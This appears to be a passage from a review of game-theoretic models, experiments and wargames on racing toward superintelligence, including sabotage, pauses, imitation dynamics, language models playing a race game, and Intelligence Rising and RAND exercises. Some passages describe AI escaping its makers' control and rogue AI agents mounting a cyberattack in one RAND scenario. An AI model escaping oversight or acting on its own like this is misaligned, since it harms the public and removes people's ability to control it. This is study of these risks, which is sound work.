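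How a government should protect its data centres depends on whether it is desirable for the threat of sabotage to work. If sabotage is the best way to prevent a reckless race, data centres should be in remote places with only moderate security, so that an attack kills few people and need not escalate. If the greater danger is a war that starts with sabotage, or a future that China dominates, the United States should harden its sites and promise severe retaliation. Delaney finds some measures useful in both cases, including research on how to verify an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a verification method, which they call speculative, in which an AI inspector would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it complied.

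### The case for a secure lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for winning the race by a wide margin. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would compress decades of weapons research into that time. He expects China to be a serious competitor, since it can build power stations faster than the United States and steal the algorithms it lacks. Keeping a lead would therefore require far better security at American laboratories.

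He also relies on the lead for safety. A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months at a critical point to make sure its systems are under control, which a two-month lead doesn't allow. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on dangerous technology.

Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty before then, because cheating would bring too great an advantage. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely, since each kept thousands of warheads and a secret programme to build more would have changed little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret programme could decide the race. This is the commitment problem again, but now neither side can trust the other's promise of restraint.

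The same problem affects Aschenbrenner's own deal. The United States would make its offer when China had the least power to enforce it, and China would see that moment coming. He acknowledges in a footnote that states would have a big incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before the leader pulled away, and he hopes the deal would prevent such attacks. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses. They also doubt the United States would use its lead to improve safety, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

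### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue against racing to superintelligence from the same two assumptions that the case for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are rational and understand this. The paper accepts both for the sake of argument.

A race to superintelligence makes war more likely, because a state that understands the stakes has a strong reason to attack a rival before the rival finishes building it. A racing state could avoid being attacked in three ways, but each has a problem. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they are not racing and the state has no need to beat them. It might keep its project secret, but a project that large uses too much power and too many chips to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because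 they think they can still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

An AI system that could defeat any army would make loss of control worse and more likely. It could destroy its maker if it escaped control. Such a military advantage requires very fast growth, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

Even a state that avoided both dangers could lose what it was trying to protect. The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Winning the race might therefore end democracy in the United States. Rendall and colleagues make a similar case by combining the risks of losing the race, going to war and losing control of the system. If a state has a 70% chance of coming first, an 80% chance of avoiding war and an 85% chance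 of keeping control, its chance of all three is about 48%.

That figure alone doesn't show that racing is a mistake, because a state that holds back while its rival continues can still suffer from the rival's victory or runaway AI. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring gradual economic gains can favour fast development without predicting a decisive advantage, though that view also removes most of the race's urgency.

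### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks its rival is at least about 11% likely to do the same, so even very imperfect verification could be enough to persuade states to hold back.

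The result depends almost entirely on the lone racer's payoff of 2. If that payoff were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would race even if it trusted the other not to. Katzke and Futerman justify the low number with the three dangers of racing, but another of their examples makes restraint much harder to justify. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that China is 20% likely to build it if the United States does not. China's success would be as bad for the United States as loss of control, so the United States builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would also hold back. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy, so those two risks must account for most of the difference between the 90% threshold here and the 11% in the game.

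Aschenbrenner would reply that no inspection can give that much assurance. Katzke and Futerman answer that a superintelligence project would need unusually large data centres, look different from ordinary commercial AI, and not yet be part of the economy. They draw on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is not deeply integrated into civilian life. In their own chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because it meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman agree about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. That exception is hard to defend while the leading projects are run by companies that sell general-purpose models to the public.

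The threat of sabotage could make racing alone less attractive. In the example with countries A and B, racing alone is worth 0.9 to A if B does nothing, which is more than the 0.5 A gets from mutual restraint. If B is certain to attack, racing alone is worth only 0.4, so A prefers restraint. The same threat could support a treaty, since B would need to trust its own ability to discover A's project in time and stop it, rather than A's word.

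### When a pause serves a state's own interest

The model that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026 contains both dilemmas and shows when each applies. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. A state that pauses takes every precaution, which removes the danger from its own system but slows it down. Four quantities determine what they choose:

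- Δ is the leading state's lead in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, measured against a safe win. At *C* = 5, disaster is five times as bad as winning is good.
- σ (sigma) is uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the more luck decides who wins.

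If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Emery-Xu and colleagues use this formula for luck, with 1/σ as the race's decisiveness. A state that races while its rival pauses gains an extra 0.15 of capability. If the two were level and σ = 0.1, this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

Suppose the states are level and the winner takes everything, so *W* = 1. If both pause, each expects a payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone expects 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. If its rival races, a state does better to pause only when *C* is above about 8.9. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when *C* is below 1.6, because each does better to race whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a trust dilemma, where each does better to pause only if it expects the other to pause.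 Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give the following outcomes for different leads, still with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Lead (Δ) | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | *C* below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | *C* below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

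A wider lead makes a secure pause possible at a lower *C*, which partly supports Aschenbrenner. The leader has room to slow down, and a laggard that fears disaster enough will then slow down too. But if *C* is only moderately high and the lead is wide, the laggard uses the pause to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion".

Both thresholds fall when winning matters less or luck matters more. For level states, cutting *W* to 0.7 lowers them from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting safety then does less to decide the race.

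The 15% is a weak point. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The questions covered advanced AI in general and did not compare a race with a pause. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the danger and still ends with a safe winner, so it describes careful development better than a lasting ban. If pausing left a 5% risk and slowed development just as much, the thresholds for level states would rise to about 2.7 and 13.8.

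States act on the value of *C* they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. They cite open letters by leading scientists, polls in which most Americans expressed concern, and a declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that any government thinks disaster would be several times as bad as victory would be good, which the thresholds require.

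Neither state in the model can attack the other. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and *C* is 3, so that the leader pauses while the laggard races. The leader's expected payoff is then about 0.45, compared with 0.88 if both paused. If the leader could use sabotage to force the laggard to pause, it would gain as long as the sabotage itself reduced its expected payoff by less than 0.43. A state that slows down because it fears disaster can therefore also have a reason to attack a rival that does not slow down.

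## Race games played by simulated populations, people and language models

The models described so far assume that every player works out its best choice. Real developers may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well, and people under pressure may not calculate at all. Researchers have studied both possibilities by simulating populations of imitators and by running race games with paid volunteers and language models.

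### How unsafe play spreads by imitation

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. The first to complete a fixed number of development steps wins a large prize. Developers also earn a small income from products they sell along the way. A safe developer pays for precautions at every step. An unsafe developer saves that cost and works *s* times as fast, but with probability *d* a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

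Some developers are always safe and some are always unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safe and then copy their rival's previous move. From time to time a developer compares its payoff with another's and may switch to the other's strategy. It is more likely to switch the more the other's payoff exceeds its own. Strategies with high payoffs therefore spread, even if no developer understands why they work.

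Suppose that the prize is much larger than the income along the way, as it would be in a short race to something very valuable. Let the prize be worth 100 for each step of the race, and let unsafe developers be 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Leaving out the small income, a developer's average payoff per unit of time is then:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 50 | 0 |
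| **Developer is unsafe** | 150(1 − *d*) | 75(1 − *d*) |

Two safe developers tie and split the prize. Against a safe developer, an unsafe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time a safe one would take, so it earns 150 unless a disaster occurs.

Developers are better off all safe than all unsafe when 50 is greater than 75(1 − *d*), which means when *d* is above 33%. But imitation favours whichever strategy earns more in a population split evenly between the two. Adding up each row shows that safe play spreads only when 50 is greater than 225(1 − *d*), or when *d* is above 78%. For any speed gain, the two thresholds are

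safe play is best for all developers: *d* > 1 − 1/*s*

safe play spreads: *d* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

Between the thresholds, all the developers would earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe play takes over. At *d* = 60%, for example, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer earns 50 if all are safe and 30 if all are unsafe, but an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 60. When *d* is between 67% and 78%, it is a trust dilemma instead, because a developer facing a safe rival does better to be safe too. Unsafe play still spreads, since a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns nothing.

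With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises from 78% to 94%, while the lower one stays at 33%. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, which then wins the race.

### When regulation helps in the imitation model

In the dilemma zone, a rule that forces everyone to be safe raises the average payoff, from 30 to 50 in the example. The rule changes little when *d* is above 78%, because safe play spreads anyway, and it lowers the average payoff when *d* is below 33%. At *d* = 10%, unsafe developers earn 67.5 each, and the rule would cut that to 50 by making everyone finish later.

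However, Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' own payoffs. They also try a version in which an unsafe developer's disaster wipes out its rival's earnings, but the thresholds stay the same because a safe developer that loses the race has almost no earnings to wipe out. Neither version counts harm to anyone outside the race. A disaster involving superintelligence would mostly harm those people, so the model's results are not a reason to leave such a race unregulated when *d* is low.

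The form of the penalty also affects how well it deters unsafe play. In the model, inspectors may catch an unsafe developer, which then loses its income for that step. Since the prize is worth far more than this income, even frequent inspections hardly discourage unsafe play in a short race. The result is the same if the developer also loses its income for many later steps, so an effective penalty would have to put the prize itself at risk.

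In a very long race the prize is too far away to matter much, so developers care mostly about current income. Han and colleagues find that caution can then spread too far. With their values and no inspections, a safe developer earns 1 per step and an unsafe one earns 2(1 − *d*), so developers as a group do better playing unsafe until *d* reaches 50%. But conditionally safe play already spreads once *d* is above 25%, so Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking when *d* is between 25% and 50%. This depends on the questionable assumption that a conditionally safe developer runs no risk when it copies an unsafe rival. If it ran the same risk as the rival, both thresholds would be 50% and caution would no longer spread too far.

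### Unequal and connected developers

In the basic model, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places about 1,000 developers on networks where each competes with its neighbours and can copy only them.

The results barely change when every developer has the same number of neighbours, but they change a lot in a "scale-free" network, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few. Unsafe play becomes rarer in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but doesn't disappear. A probable reason is that neighbours imitate a successful hub. An unsafe hub is soon surrounded by unsafe rivals and earns less, while a safe hub is surrounded by safe ones and keeps earning well.

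A few influential developers can therefore shift the whole population. In short races in the dilemma zone, making the best-connected developers always play safe sharply reduces unsafe play among the rest. In long races, one developer in the largest hub that always plays safe is usually enough to make everyone play safe, even when all would earn more from unsafe play.

This effect offers limited encouragement to a leading laboratory that hopes to set an example, because it largely vanishes when Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's payoff by its number of links. Hubs are influential in the model mainly because they compete in more races and so earn more in total. The few leading AI companies all compete with one another, so they are more like the basic population than a network with hubs.

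### An experiment with human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people do in a similar race. The researchers recruited 471 people through the online panel Prolific, of whom 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 choices they made after the first round.

Each participant played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, and an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps. The choices also earned points at once:

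| | Rival chose safe | Rival chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chose safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chose unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so the average length was nine rounds and nobody knew which round would be the last. When the race ended, the company with more steps won 100 points, or each company got 50 if they were tied.

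Unsafe choices carried a risk of a "setback" that wiped out all the player's points from the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. Its probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they played.

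The researchers added the 10% group after players in the first two groups did not behave as their model had predicted. Its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time. The difference between groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis accounts for players' backgrounds and for the influence of paired players on each other. The groups also differed in who took part, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that people respond to the size of the risk.

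### Why a small lead is so tempting

The rules help explain why even a 90% maximum risk did not make people play safe. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum risk and an opponent who always plays safe, a player who is also safe throughout earns 9 points from the rounds and half the prize, a total of 59. A player who is unsafe throughout earns 21.6 points from the rounds and wins the whole prize, but has a 60% chance of losing everything, so the expected payoff is 40% of 121.6, or about 49.

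A player who is unsafe in just one round gets half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Before any setback, the player has 2.4 points from the unsafe round, 8 from the others and 100 from the prize. The chance of a setback is only one-ninth of 60%, or about 6.7%, so the expected payoff is about 103 points.

| Unsafe rounds out of nine | Points before any setback | Chance of a setback | Expected payoff |
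|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 59 |
| 1 | 110.4 | 6.7% | 103 |
| 2 | 111.8 | 13.3% | 97 |
| 7 | 118.8 | 46.7% | 63 |
| 9 | 121.6 | 60% | 49 |

A single unsafe round raises the payoff so much because even the smallest lead wins everything, while the risk rises only in proportion to the number of unsafe rounds. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe round is still worth about 99. The opponent who stayed safe gets 8.6 instead of 59.

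If the opponent also plays unsafe once, the two are level again and each expects 56, slightly less than if both had stayed safe. If both play unsafe throughout, each expects about 27. The players therefore face a dilemma over the whole race.

As in Armstrong and colleagues' original model, luck does not affect who is ahead, so a tiny advantage is as good as a large one. Players would no longer be tempted to play an unsafe round if they divided the prize in proportion to their steps. One unsafe round would then increase a player's share from 50 to about 51.4 points, but the player's expected payoff would fall from 59 to about 58.

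### How players responded to rivals and to falling behind

After the preregistered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an unsafe choice. A coefficient of 0.607, for example, multiplies the odds by e^0.607, or about 1.8. The table converts each coefficient into its effect on a player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time. The *p*-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the factor had no effect.

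| Factor | Coefficient | Chance of an unsafe choice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last choice was unsafe | 0.607 to 0.863 | 65% to 70% | *p* of 0.002 or less |
| Player is one step behind, and both last chose safe | 0.296 | 57% | *p* = 0.048 |
| Player's own first choice was unsafe | 0.207 to 0.291 | 55% to 57% | *p* below 0.05 in one version, below 0.1 in the others |

The response to a rival's unsafe choice is the best-supported finding, and it fits many earlier experiments in which people repay their opponent's last move. But the estimate falls to 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) in the preregistered type of regression. That regression gives each pair its own baseline, so part of the larger estimate may come from differences between pairs. An increase of 0.282 would raise a player's chance of choosing unsafely from 50% to 57%.

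The effect of falling behind is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. The *p*-value rises from 0.048 to 0.113 if the regression leaves out the player's first choice. The effect also applies only when both players have just been safe. Among players who have just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead are, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over all these situations gives a coefficient of 0.106 in the opposite direction. In that regression, leaders are slightly less safe than players who are behind, but this could also be chance.

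Cause and effect are hard to separate here because unsafe choices move a player ahead, so the leaders include many people who were inclined to make unsafe choices from the start. The researchers caution that their estimates are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

The rules also gave players who fell behind a reason to be unsafe. The loser of the race can't suffer a setback, so a player who can't catch up can collect the higher points for unsafe rounds at no risk. Staying behind can even be the best plan. Against an opponent who is always unsafe, a player who starts safe and then copies the opponent finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 points after nine rounds. Matching the opponent from the start leads to a tie, which is worth only 6.8 points when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%. Coming second would not give the same protection to a laboratory that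 feared a rival's superintelligence.

Fernández Domingos and Han also fit an evolutionary model to their data, using the three strategies from the earlier model plus a fourth that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. If developers strongly favour strategies with higher payoffs, the model predicts that unsafe play will be almost universal at a 10% maximum and almost absent at 90%. People played unsafe 64% of the time at the 10% maximum and 56% at 90%. The model comes close to these figures only if imitation is weak and players often switch strategy at random, so the match is poor evidence that imitation explains what people did.

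### How far the experiment applies to laboratories

Because every participant had a rival, the researchers can't tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, so some people may have chosen it without caring about the race.

A disaster in this game also harms only the winner, who loses points, so players never had to weigh a danger to their rival or to the public. Holding back fully protected them from a setback. In a race to superintelligence, a project that holds back could still suffer from a rival's disaster, and in Tan's model this removes the deterrent effect altogether.

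The stakes were also small. The prize of 100 points was worth £2, so playing unsafe once in the worked race would gain a player about 88 pence. People might be more careful with a company's future, or more willing to gamble if losing meant the end of the company. The participants also decided alone and anonymously, with at most two minutes for each choice. A laboratory has staff who can object, customers and regulators who may find out, and months to reconsider. Unlike the participants, it can also talk to its rivals.

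### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, August 2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against copies of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their experiment.

Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time over those rounds. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk, as these rates for five of them show. The human figures exclude the first round.

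| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 had the sharpest response. It was unsafe in almost every round at a 10% maximum and in almost none at 90%, a change that can't be seen in its average of 33%. The switch makes some sense for a model playing its own copy, though Opus 5 may not have calculated the payoffs. At a 10% maximum, each player expects 61 points if both are always unsafe and 59 if both are always safe. Once the maximum is above about 13%, both do worse if they are always unsafe.

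Similar averages can also come from very different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano's rate is close to the human one, but its choices had little to do with its rival's previous move, which was the best predictor of human choices. Pham and colleagues grouped similar races and found eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. Simulated laboratories run by copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety among human players, even if their average matched the human average.

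### Whether the models understood the game

A language model can give a valid answer without understanding the game, so Pham and colleagues tested comprehension using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven main models. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly and always found the right points for a single round. But it was right only 37% of the time when reconstructing the current state of the race, 22% when updating that state and 17% when calculating expected payoffs. The test does not show how well the seven main models understood the game, and larger models might do much better.

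Changing how the game was presented, without changing its rules, also changed Qwen's choices. A card showing the immediate consequences of each option raised its rate of unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. Another test replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q and presented the same game through different stories. The choice of story affected play when P meant safe, but not when Q meant safe. The largest gap between a story and a plain description was 34 percentage points. Qwen failed the comprehension test for these versions, so its choices in them reflect the wording more than any strategy.

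Instructions about attitude to risk had an even larger effect on the main models. The researchers described the company's executive to five of the seven at six levels of willingness to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. By contrast, people's own attitude to risk had almost no connection with how they played. A company that used such a model to help make decisions could get cautious or reckless advice depending on how it described the task.

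The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, but only with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither became steadily less safe with more rivals, contrary to what most of the formal models would predict. But adding players also changed the points for each round and the length of the instructions, so these races can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor.

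GPT-5-nano became less safe as it fell behind when it had no instructions about attitude, making unsafe choices 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. The order reversed when the instructions described the boldest attitudes, with unsafe choices 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal arises because unsafe choices put a player in the lead. The same problem makes the human evidence on falling behind hard to interpret. An experiment could isolate the effect of falling behind by randomly assigning players a lead or a deficit before their first choice.

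## Exercises in which officials and experts play out the race

A tabletop exercise is a role-play in which people act as decision-makers in an invented crisis. A facilitator describes the situation, asks the players what they will do and, in some designs, decides what happens next. Armed forces have long used such games for training and planning. Players can propose almost anything, including a treaty, a theft or a blockade, whereas players in the race experiments could only choose between safe and unsafe development.

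This freedom makes the results harder to interpret, because no two sessions are alike. An exercise can show which options occur to people and which arguments persuade them, but not how likely a war is.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began developing Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, in 2018. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play.

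Usually, two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two more play technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu or Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses two policy actions, which it can make up freely, and divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances depend on which others. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep their own choices secret from everyone except the facilitator.

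The tree has four levels. The top one is what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. AGI is one form of it, so a game can end before anyone builds superintelligence.

Facilitators score each team's soft power, military power, cyber power and budget, and use the scores to help decide whether an action succeeds. They also track global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10. In one example it falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because of hostile acts between the states and unresolved problems with new AI products.

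Teams can also spend research capacity on safety. When a team deploys top-level AI, a dice roll usually helps decide whether the system is safe. Each deploying team rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for a bad ending. Several teams often finish on the same final turn. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, two systems would both be safe 64% of the time, and three would all be safe only 51% of the time. A close race therefore produces more systems that could fail, a danger that Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out.

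### What happened in the games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly describe how often things happened in words instead of counts:

| Event | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| States competed through companies they supported | Most games |
| States competed directly | A large minority of games |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
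| China seized Taiwan's chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| A state used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one defection |
| A team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was but put most of their research into capability. Near the end, they hurried to fill gaps in their safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it. No team delayed deployment over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew about the risks. Teams that stopped earlier, before anyone had reached the top level, often got better outcomes. Starting early also matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

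In the games, races between states often ended in the preventive attack that the theory predicts. The runner-up was usually a government allied with its own companies, and it attacked because it feared that the leader's AI would end its independence. It might use a cyberattack to halt the leader's research, or to steal the AI system if it was already finished. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events. Late in the game, one side often led in AI while the other led in cyber power, so a theft on the last turn could erase a lead built over the whole game.

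Building up cyber power could upset the balance more than building up military power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this is because teams could build up cyber power in secret, while everyone could see a military build-up. Secrecy also weakens restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

Agreements rarely held. After teams signed a treaty, some facilitators secretly asked each one whether it would comply or cheat, and made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Negotiations usually failed if they began only when the top level was close. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and then agreed on strict verification.

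After running these games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues became more worried about a war over AI. They now think a good outcome often depends on an agreement that whoever wins will let other governments stay independent. They would even accept a Chinese victory on those terms, since it would be far better than a global catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise that such an agreement faces the commitment problem, since the winner could break its promise. Like Delaney, they suggest building the promise into the AI systems, but they would also let the other side check the systems. Each state would then have to let its main rival examine its most sensitive technology, which they say would take unprecedented cooperation.

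### How much came from the rules and the players

The game's design contributed to some of these results. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, and they made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality. These choices were partly responsible when governments in the game reacted too late. The secret question about complying with a treaty also reminded every team that it could cheat.

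Players may also have been more reckless because the session was about to end. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, players on the last turn have no future payoffs to lose, so they risk little by attacking or rushing deployment. After hours of play, they may also want to see what happens when they deploy the AI.

This makes it hard to interpret the fact that no team delayed deployment. Even if the games had been 43 independent trials with a fair choice in each, the true rate of delay could have been as high as about 7%. That range would apply only to similar people playing by similar rules, not to the leaders of a real company whose own families would be in danger.

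Most of the players were not officials. Of the 43 games, five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups. Half of these were for university courses, other training courses or student groups, and only four were for AI companies. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Players therefore usually had some expertise, but few had ever had to make decisions like those in the game.

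The players were also mostly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the Chinese team took safety at least as seriously as the American team and was often more predictable. This is better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of how China would behave. Similarly, agreements tended to break down when the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, but the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president.

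Finally, the frequencies in the table come largely from memory. The facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. Three of the paper's four authors designed the game, ran it and later supplied the recollections, which the fourth collected and helped them organise. They acknowledge these problems, including the risk that they steered games towards the stories they expected. "Quite a few games" is therefore a rough impression, and we can't use it to calculate the probability that a losing state would attack.

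### RAND's "Day After" exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter format, used by the research organisation RAND, in which all the players belong to one government. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In many sessions they play the US president's most senior security advisers, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They hear about a crisis, discuss options that their "staff" have prepared and recommend a response. The crisis then develops, and they do it again.

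The rival's moves are scripted, and no team plays the rival, so the exercise can show what might tempt a government to act against a rival but not whether the rival would back down or retaliate. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND uses them to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would want in a crisis.

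RAND has run many more sessions than it has described in detail. Girven counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over one year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of these simulations, with players including policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions of a scenario about an AI-designed virus. The 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and specialists.

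The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith ran six times (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, 2025). In it, American intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

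Players first had to decide whether to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge for itself how advanced each project was, and whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies, and also considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

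The players disagreed on what to do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Players who expected whoever came first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

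In their summary, Predd and colleagues don't say how many players took each side, or distinguish sabotage from milder ways of slowing China down. Even a unanimous result from six sessions would leave a lot of uncertainty. If none of six independent groups chose to attack, the true rate could still be as high as 39%.

The disagreement fits the theory of preventive attack. But it can't show that expecting a lasting advantage caused players to favour aggression, because they already held their beliefs before the exercise. Seeing China as a dangerous enemy, for example, might have led a player both to expect a lasting first-mover advantage and to favour a hard line.

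### Mistaking an accident for an attack

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario shows how losing control of AI could start a conflict between rivals, though it is not about a race. In the four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, the United States suffers a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

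The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, so they made finding the source quickly a high priority. But they noted that most AI expertise is in private companies and that the government would need information from the owners of the affected networks.

In a real race, even an ordinary fault can look like sabotage. A government under attack from a rogue system might therefore retaliate against its rival when the two most need to work together to contain the system.

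### Testing what changes players' decisions

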